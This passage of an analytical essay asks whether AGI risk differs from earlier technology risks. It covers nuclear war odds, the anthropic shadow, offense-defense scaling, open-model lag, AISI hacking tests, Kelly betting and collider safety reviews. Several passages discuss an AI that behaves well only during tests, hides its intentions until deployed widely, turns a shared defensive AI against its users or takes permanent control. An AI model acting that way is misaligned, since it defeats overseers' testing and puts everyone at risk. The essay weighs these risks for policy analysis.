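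The record is much less useful for telling small risks apart. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. Yet over the next century, the lower risk means a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, while the higher one makes it more likely than not. The record since 1945 is therefore consistent both with the view that nuclear weapons have proved safe and with the view that they will destroy civilization within a few generations.

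The risk of nuclear war has certainly not been constant. Suppose it was one in three in 1962 and 0.5 percent in each of the other 80 years. The chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would then have been about 45 percent, almost the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. But if no crisis like the one in 1962 happens again, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century is 39 percent, compared with 63 percent under the steady risk. The risk in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. The Cuban crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline, and that fear may have made later years safer.

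### Can survivors trust the record?

Anyone alive to study history will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the world has been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 possible histories of one period, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that people survive. An eruption therefore appears in 5 of the 55 histories with survivors, or one in eleven. The true rate of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high.

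Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because long survival is evidence that the risk is low. If 1,000 planets face no risk and 1,000 others each have a 50 percent chance of extinction every century, then after ten centuries only about one of the dangerous planets still has anyone living on it. Every surviving population sees a past without extinction, but nearly all of them live on safe planets.

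Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a planet where extinction is impossible. She would take a long run without a fatal eruption as evidence that such eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history has essentially the same evidence, so he should draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have been there to see a fatal eruption. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about some of the principles behind this argument, especially when the number of people who ever live depends on chance. His reasoning still seems stronger than the opposing view, which implies that survival is uninformative just because nobody could have observed extinction.

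The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little difference to estimates of the risk of nuclear war, because such a war would probably leave survivors. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving one (an invented figure), accepting the anthropic shadow would raise the upper bound on that risk only from 3.6 to about 4 percent a year. The dispute would matter much more for an AGI that killed everyone, but we have no record of surviving AGI to correct.

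Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses the anthropic shadow to dismiss the long history of failed prophecies of doom. People can notice that a prophet was wrong only if they are still alive, so the author suggests that doomsday preachers may be better at predicting doom than they seem. If Thomas is right, however, each failed prophecy is at least weak evidence against them.

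### When does a repeated warning fail?

Scott Alexander offers another defense of repeated warnings, one that doesn't depend on extinction. In his example from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a patient wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor warns that it may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies. Alexander concludes that when something is bound to happen eventually, warning that it might happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction.

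The doctor is right because any drug is harmful in a large enough dose, but there is usually no guarantee that a technology people warn about will eventually cause harm. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one reader asked how many safe doses the doctor would need to see before admitting that the drug was harmless. Another complained that predictions of danger from AGI never give a date, so nothing can prove them false.

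A third reader showed how a forecaster can avoid this problem. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days and think each day equally likely. One quiet day should hardly change your mind. After 990 quiet days, the chance that it will happen has fallen to about 50 percent, because if it were going to happen, there was only a 1 percent chance that it would take this long. The forecaster could be wrong about any particular day, but had to say in advance how many quiet days would cast doubt on the whole forecast. If someone issues a warning and would never lower their confidence in it, the warning gives other people no information about the danger.

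Alexander's example also assumes that the fatal dose stays fixed. One commenter thought that letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia was safer late in the war than it would have been at the start, because Russia's earlier threats had lost their force. People can adapt between steps, as software companies did after the early internet worms.

Still, if millions of people take the same dose and come to no harm, that is strong evidence that the dose is safe, but much weaker evidence that a dose ten times as large would be.

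### Which dangers are still open?

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when people learn how to cause a harm, and closes when they gain an affordable protection against it or lose the ability to cause it. The nuclear vulnerability remains open because no defense can reliably stop a large attack. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is compatible with a high risk over the next century, so a defender of the case for stopping rival AGI projects can fairly say that catastrophe has only been postponed.

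The same is true of engineered pathogens, which have a much shorter record. Even if COVID-19 had nothing to do with a laboratory, the 14 years without a catastrophe since the ferret experiments were published would rule out only annual risks above about 19 percent. Scientists can also do more each year, so the danger is growing. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet program, showed that a government may try to engineer pathogens as weapons.

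Ordinary recombinant DNA work is different because its safety has been tested in practice. Biologists have repeated it millions of times without the epidemics that people feared in 1974.

Reactors have had serious accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, so people have seen what a bad one does. More will probably happen, but an accident at one plant can release only the radioactive material kept there. Reactors might still contribute to a nuclear war by helping countries build bombs, though Miller's figures provide little evidence of this.

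The "not yet" reply is weakest for encryption. Billions of people already use it, the police have adapted, and nobody has described how wider use would by itself destroy civilization. Without such an explanation, someone could say the same about the printing press, so the reply would also prove too much.

Most of the critics' usual examples therefore still hold. The reply casts doubt on the recombinant DNA example only where people use the technology to make dangerous germs. It also shows that nuclear weapons would be a poor example for critics. But even where the danger remains, a defender has to show that force would have reduced it.

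## Does AGI favor attackers more than earlier technologies did?

Nobody can reliably stop a large missile attack, whereas software companies eventually got the early internet worms under control. The proliferation argument assumes that many groups will soon have AGI, and that defenders won't keep up with a dangerous AGI because stopping it will be more like stopping missiles than stopping worms.

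### When both sides try harder

The offense-defense balance is how much a given amount of effort achieves for an attacker relative to a defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that it depends on who is fighting, how, and what the attacker wants, so a technology may favor attackers in one kind of conflict and defenders in another. They also argue that the balance can change when both sides spend more. Earlier scholars had often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that an invader who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses would need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

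Suppose a program has 10 flaws that nobody knows about. An attacker and a defender search separately, and each finds a random selection. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed. If there are *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws.

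| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender each find so few flaws that they seldom find the same ones, so extra effort by both mainly helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they expect it in ground wars too. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion of 1940 took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

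They expect automated tools for finding flaws to follow the same course, helping attackers at first and defenders once the tools can find most of the flaws. Defenders may benefit sooner if everybody's tools tend to find the same flaws. But the simple model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

The last few flaws also matter a lot if the attacker needs only one. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker can still choose from about ten that the defender missed. People might not recover from even one unsafe AGI, though a bank can recover from ten break-ins.

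### Missiles, germs and ciphers

Extra effort on both sides doesn't always end up helping the defender. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at every incoming missile, and each interceptor succeeds four times out of five (an invented figure). Two missiles out of 10 get through, and 200 out of 1,000. To escape this pattern, the defender would have to fill the sky with enough interceptors to block every path, and they would get in each other's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who analyzed missiles fired at a warship, think larger numbers probably favor the attacker at every scale.

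Countries with nuclear weapons therefore rely on deterrence, the threat of destroying whoever attacks them. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that the effects of a technology depend mostly on strategy and politics, and that missile defenses can be destabilizing. A country that thought it could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Although nuclear weapons are very hard to stop, 81 years have passed without nuclear war. Deterrence can't stop a madman or an accident, however.

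This also makes the historical record hard to interpret. Some people infer from the lack of a long-run trend in war deaths that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that war deaths don't measure this balance. Countries may fight less because attacks have become easier and everyone is afraid of them.

Unlike missiles, which strongly favor the attacker, encryption strongly favors the defender. Lengthening a key adds far less computation for the user than for anyone trying to guess it, so faster computers on both sides help the defender.

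Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, and the logic of their model is not very reassuring about them. A vaccine protects a person somewhat as a patch protects a computer. But a software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, whereas producing and administering billions of vaccine doses takes months or years, while the germ keeps spreading. Deterrence also fails against attackers who are willing to die. If AI makes pathogens much easier to design, attackers may therefore gain more from that than from AI that finds software flaws.

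### The falling cost of a dangerous capability

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a non-proliferation policy to keep terrorists from misusing AI. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights (the learned numbers needed to run them), and technical safeguards would make the models refuse to help with attacks. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts that such misuse could kill millions but thinks the policy can't work for long.

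Her reason is that the cost of the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any particular level of ability keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can find out who is building the most advanced system by watching a few enormous data centers, but to keep everyone from having a model that can help a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

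Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. Suppose the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb, and how enriched it had to be, had kept falling. At first, governments would only have had to watch enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium. Eventually, they would have had to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become both more intrusive and less effective. Toner's bomb becomes easy to make gradually, which gives people time to prepare, unlike the bomb in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, which is easy to make from the beginning.

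Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the newest models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and lasts until models with that ability are widely available. Defenders could use it to secure power grids, build the best models into ordinary security software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying the open release of the newest models, so she supports some controls. She doubts her strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

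In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also favor preparation, or resilience, over non-proliferation. They call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium because it is hard to produce, but the main techniques for building AI are already public. If someone found a much cheaper way to train a model, the controls could fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. Resilience relies on many separate defenses, so the failure of one does less harm.

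Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs into other software to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have long searched for flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including an attacker, can download one, but defenders paid for most of the development and had better access to the software they were testing. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps after an attacker reads the instructions, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

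They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little to prepare them. This is a serious weakness in the case for resilience, because resilience requires thousands of organizations to do tedious work before anything has gone wrong, while a chokepoint requires one competent authority. Still, the two policies can work together, since a chokepoint that lasts only two years gives those organizations two more years to prepare.

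Toner's reasoning about costs also makes a good case for step 2 of the proliferation argument, that a dangerous capability spreads whether or not the first holder helps, even though she and other critics of non-proliferation might be expected to oppose that argument. Once one company has built an AGI, other groups have a fixed level of ability to match. Suppose the first AGI costs $10 billion and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds a year (both invented figures). After five years it costs about $41 million, and after ten about $170,000. Thousands of organizations, and eventually many individuals, could then afford one.

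### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in resilience rests on the view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to reorganize their work around them. They think the best protection against misuse lies outside the AI model, since a model has no way to distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a swindler's. Mail filters and secure browsers work without the model having to make that distinction. They also argue that keeping powerful models scarce would deprive defenders of tools that determined attackers could build for themselves.

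The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labor market but not of the danger. He argues that AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities in many fields at once, and even its developers don't know beforehand what those will be. That would shorten the adaptation buffer, because defenders can't prepare for an ability that nobody has forecast.

Other critics object to comparing AI with electricity. They say earlier machines extended what people could do, whereas AI increasingly does the thinking itself. In chess, a person working with a computer seemed for some years to be better than the computer alone, but by the mid-2010s the person had little to add. The critics also point out that slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't slow down an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, so their case about misuse has to rest on the strength of defenses, which can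 partly be measured.

### How long is the buffer?

Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model. After its release, the developer can't withdraw it or see what people do with it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of the adaptation buffer.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. It counted an open model as having caught up when its score was no longer significantly worse. If Epoch had required a higher score, the lag would have been six months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, compared the hacking ability of the Chinese models GLM-5.2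 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with that of earlier closed models.

| What was compared | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

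The two series show opposite trends in the lag. AISI's latest figures may be slightly too high, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Epoch warns that its own may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen, and companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But even double Epoch's figure is only eight months, which is very little time for a hospital that still runs old software.

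The gap in hacking may also have grown since the spring. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in ability from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said that its estimate of how far open models lag could not be used to predict whether they would make the same jumps. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models.

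Developers can also choose to widen the gap. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned open release. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, according to the company's unverified measurements, but the score was still higher than its predecessor's. China had just proposed export controls on AI that generates malicious software. These steps are modest but are evidence against the assumption that every developer will release whatever it can build.

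### What AI can do to a network

AISI also tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by the spring, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

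In December, AISI ran a harder test on a network it had built called Zero Energy, which had modern protections and no planted route through it. The models were asked to take administrative control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built their own tools.

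The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company would be. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection. A mistake in the network's setup let the models skip a stage of the attack. Most importantly, no security staff were watching. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

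These exercises show that attackers can now mount a much larger effort with the same resources, which raises *A* in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. None of them measures the offense-defense balance, because nobody was defending. A fair test would give both sides the same AI and let the defenders start first.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to give defenders such a start by letting selected organizations use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether defenders are winning, because nobody knows how many exist. Fixing 5,000 flaws would put defenders well past the point where extra effort starts to favor them if there were 6,000 in total, but they would have hardly begun if there were a million. A more useful measure is how often attackers with equivalent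 models still get in after the fixes are released, including at organizations that are slow to install them.

### When the AI is the attacker

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who use AI as a tool. We can learn about this danger from past technologies, because people have always used new tools to rob, spy on and kill each other, and the defenses against an AI-assisted burglar resemble those against any other burglar. The proliferation argument is mainly about a different danger, an AI that acts against people on its own. Toner says her case doesn't cover this danger. She writes that people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adapting over time would work.

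Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI causes disaster by pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend, a speculative risk, meaning its probability may be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out the collision. They expect companies to notice bad behavior long before they trust an AI with anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. If an AI learned to behave well only during tests, researchers could catch it by examining its internal workings and using other AI systems. Secure networks and power grids would also protect people from a hostile AI.

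This is reasonable for crude failures. But the risk from AI depends on what companies build and how carefully they test it, while nobody's actions affected the asteroid's path. Competition may also lead a company to deploy a system before there is good reason to trust it. The paperclip robot is easy to catch because it misbehaves openly. An AI that hid its intentions well would pass the early tests, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a reactor or a vaccine.

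Two assumptions in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model give two more reasons for caution. First, the model treats the number of flaws as fixed, but an AGI might invent kinds of attack that no defender had thought to look for. Unlike the Morris worm, which could only repeat the few tricks its author had given it, the AI models in the Zero Energy test tried new approaches when they met an obstacle. Second, the model assumes that defensive effort helps the defender. If banks, hospitals and governments all depended on the same AI for protection, and that AI turned against them, more spending on defense would have given the attacker more access. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about a milder version of this problem, in which one flaw in a popular model exposes every product built on it, so they prefer many competing models.

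They concede, however, that some of their remedies could backfire. Releasing open models and encouraging competition would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. So the best policy against human attackers could make an AI attacker more dangerous, and whether to adopt it depends on which danger is greater.

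Experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty before anyone builds an AGI. One team of researchers could train AI systems to pursue hidden goals, and other teams could use the best available AI to look for those goals without being told which systems had them. If the other teams reliably found them, defenders of the proliferation argument should be less sure that protection can't keep up with attackers. Repeated failures, especially with more capable systems, would support the argument.

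| Condition | People who misuse AI | An AI that acts against people |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Yes: open-weight models follow the best closed ones within about a year | Probably: the first AGI may need a vast data center, but matching it would get cheaper |
| Defense | Partly: patches, screening and monitoring help, but many organizations are slow and a new pathogen could outrun them | Unknown: secure systems would help, but nobody has tested them against an adversary more capable than the defenders |

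## Is the worst outcome of AGI different in kind from earlier harms?

When a defense fails, people can usually repair the damage, as Maersk did after the NotPetya attack. A harm is bounded if people can recover from it, however large it is. The people who most fear AGI think its worst failure would leave nobody to rebuild, and they say this sets it apart from reactors, gene splicing and encryption.

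### Why not stake everything on a good bet?

Scott Alexander relied on this difference in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post answering Aaronson's comparison of AI with nuclear power. He agreed that opposition to nuclear power had done great harm, and that fear of new technology usually does. He thinks science and technology are a very good bet, but he also thinks nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good.

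He illustrates this with Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much of your money to stake on a gamble that favors you. Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin flip, double or nothing, and you guess right 75 percent of the time. Every dollar you stake becomes $1.50 on average. If you stake everything on each of five flips, you will have about $7,600 on average, but you have only a 24 percent chance (0.75^5) of winning all five and a 76 percent chance of losing everything.

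For a double-or-nothing bet with a chance *p* of winning, the Kelly rule is to stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of your money. Here *p* is 0.75, so the stake is half. This fraction is the *f* that maximizes *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), the average logarithm of the growth in your money, which shows how a typical gambler does over many bets.

| Share staked on each flip | Average growth per flip | Typical growth per flip |
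|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | Ruin at the first loss |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few gamblers become enormously rich, while nearly everyone who stakes too much goes broke.

Alexander then imagines a world that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. Some people die in accidents, and the rest live in safety and abundance. If the world tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, it survives only if all ten go well, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

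### What the casino leaves out

The figure of 1 in 1,024 depends on Alexander's assumption that each of the ten gambles has even odds. If each had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the world would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all. At one in a million, it would have a 99.999 percent chance. Alexander is right that people can recover from a series of accidents but not from extinction, though he hasn't shown that AI is likely to cause extinction.

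Taken strictly, the Kelly rule also forbids more than Alexander intends. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who follows the rule and can only stake everything or nothing must refuse any bet with any chance of ruin. Alexander concedes that the first vaccination carried a minute chance of producing a germ that killed everybody, but he doesn't think people should have refused it. He also says that people should sometimes risk everything. So he needs to estimate how likely the disaster is, as well as show that nobody could recover from it.

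Several of his readers thought he had the bet backwards. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that refusing a technology is the 100 percent bet, because people can pursue a technology by degrees. Another pointed out that AI research consists of many projects, such as a chess program or a chatbot, and that the Kelly rule allows a gambler to raise the stakes as long as earlier bets turn out well.

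Refusing to build AGI could also mean losing a great deal, if AGI would have prevented a nuclear war or cured a major disease. Alexander himself finds the prospect of a world that never builds AI depressing. But people can usually reverse a refusal, as the biologists did when they resumed gene splicing after seven months. A stronger objection to his argument is that people could build AGI gradually, but this works only if each step shows how dangerous the next would be. Alexander doubts that each step would show this, because a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies of it.

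Another reader correctly observed that a gambler can leave the casino, whereas a laboratory that declines to build AGI is still exposed to the risks taken by others who build it. This is why the proliferation argument calls for stopping rival projects as well as declining to build AGI. But a war to stop them could also put most of civilization at stake.

### Earlier fears of destroying the world

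AGI is not the first technology that experts thought might kill everyone. In 1942, as American physicists began to design the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would heat the air around it, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, after several bombs had already exploded. Air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse also gives off energy as radiation. The three physicists found that even under assumptions that favored a fire, the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

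A similar alarm arose in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle collider on Long Island, was about to start and some people feared it would create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but mentioned another speculative possibility, a form of matter called strangelets. Although he added that a disaster was not plausible, reporters took up the story.

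A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If it were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), this could happen only if strangelets existed, formed stable lumps, and carried a negative charge, although theory strongly favors a positive one. The RHIC particle collider would also have to be able to make them.

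Wilczek and three other physicists wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* for the laboratory. They called the disasters "firmly excluded" by established physics, partly because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

The comparison is imperfect, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon scatters debris at high speed, whereas a head-on collision in a machine might leave a slow strangelet that is more likely to stick to something. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this difficulty in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* Their argument, in simplified form, runs as follows:

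1. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in open space, and at some rate these collisions would produce strangelets if colliders can.
2. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the strangelets down, and new stars would absorb them as they formed.
3. The strangelets would then destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.
4. So the chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet is below 2 in a billion per year.

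They thought this put the machine's safety "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that somebody could always invent a special hypothesis to escape the argument. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for such hypotheses and found some, though they did not affect the separate theoretical case that dangerous strangelets don't exist. He also noted that the laboratory's reviewers, in a later version of their report, expressly declined to say what risk of destroying the Earth would be acceptable.

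### When the calculation may be wrong

A very low estimate can be misleading even if nobody finds a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

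Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a thousand times the reported figure.

The strangelet estimate took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk that the estimate allowed. Ord and colleagues add that RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety, which had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the anthropic shadow. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

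Nuclear physicists have made larger mistakes. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced the report on the atmosphere.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which started in 2008, raised the same fears about black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who analyzed its safety, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small mostly reflects confidence in the argument behind it. His published analysis with Steven Giddings is more reassuring than the number, because it includes backup arguments in case the first is wrong. Any black holes the LHC made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their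 electric charge, and we would have noticed charged ones by now, since cosmic rays would make them too. If they somehow lost their charge and could still consume the Earth quickly, they would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can see.

Ord and his co-authors considered whether their reasoning proves too much, since nobody can show that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that holding on to it is just as likely to be fatal, so the two tiny chances cancel. A fear therefore needs a mechanism that makes the action riskier than its alternative. The fear of strangelets barely met that test, and the fear of AGI meets it more easily.

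But nobody can do for AGI what these physicists did for nitrogen and strangelets. They knew what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, and they had well-tested equations for most of it. No equation gives the goals an AI will acquire in training or how much it could do to achieve them, and both depend on what developers and governments decide.

Nature hasn't already run the experiment for AGI, as it has for particle colliders with cosmic rays. Nielsen discusses whether water could take some form that would ruin the Earth's oceans. The oceans' survival so far doesn't rule this out, because even in billions of years only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules arise by chance. Somebody who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. AI developers also search deliberately, so we can't infer that AGI is safe from the fact that it has never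 arisen by accident.

Nobody has calculated that AGI would kill everyone, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilization is not extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked every major institution would still need some way of killing the survivors. It wouldn't need to kill them to take permanent control, which would also be an unrecoverable harm, but it is hard to say in advance that survivors could never regain control.

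### Taleb's precautionary principle

One response to a risk that nobody can calculate is to refuse it until somebody can. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend this for a limited class of risks that they call ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They argue that anyone proposing an action suspected of risking ruin must show with near certainty that it is safe. In their view, the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits doesn't apply, because the harm from ruin is in effect infinite.

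They also argue that repeating a small risk eventually makes ruin practically certain. If you take a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times, you have a 63 percent chance of being ruined. That is true as long as the risk stays the same. If people learned enough from each attempt to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about 2 in 10,000, however often they tried.

Taleb and colleagues would exempt nuclear power from their principle, at least in small quantities, because a reactor accident is local and well studied. They would apply it to genetically modified crops because these can breed irreversibly with wild plants and because a few varieties cover enormous areas. By 2014, almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified, and most people eat corn in some form. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the argument that these crops prevent famine, comparing it to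 urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

This principle may itself prove too much. Its proponents think scientists can tell that a risk is systemic from how widely things are connected, without working out how the harm would occur. By that test, the internet, container ships and air travel would all need proof of safety, as would the first potatoes brought from the Americas to Europe. They answer that farmers had developed potatoes slowly and locally, so a harmful variety would have died out. They also exempt antibiotics "provided the scale remains limited to the local", but doctors prescribe antibiotics all over the world. Nobody has described a plausible way for modified corn to end humanity, which puts it in much the same position as the pencil.

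Treating ruin as infinitely bad also raises the earlier problem with infinite losses. If a famine might start a war that ended civilization, we couldn't use the principle to decide whether to ban the crops.

The principle Taleb and his co-authors propose fits AGI better than it fits corn, since people have at least described how an AGI might do unrecoverable harm. But it doesn't support the proliferation argument. They warn that adding something new to a complex system to prevent harm is likely to create new dangers, and they prefer to remove the cause of the threat. So they would presumably tell a company not to build AGI, rather than to build one and use it against everybody else's.

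### How likely would extinction have to be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He starts from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so it is reasonable to spend money studying even a risk that small.

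Using force requires much stronger justification. The table applies the earlier decision rule to extinction, counting only the eight billion people now alive. Its figures use invented costs, treat each response as halving the risk, and exclude the lost benefits of AGI.

| Response | Cost, in lives or their equivalent | Risk of extinction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
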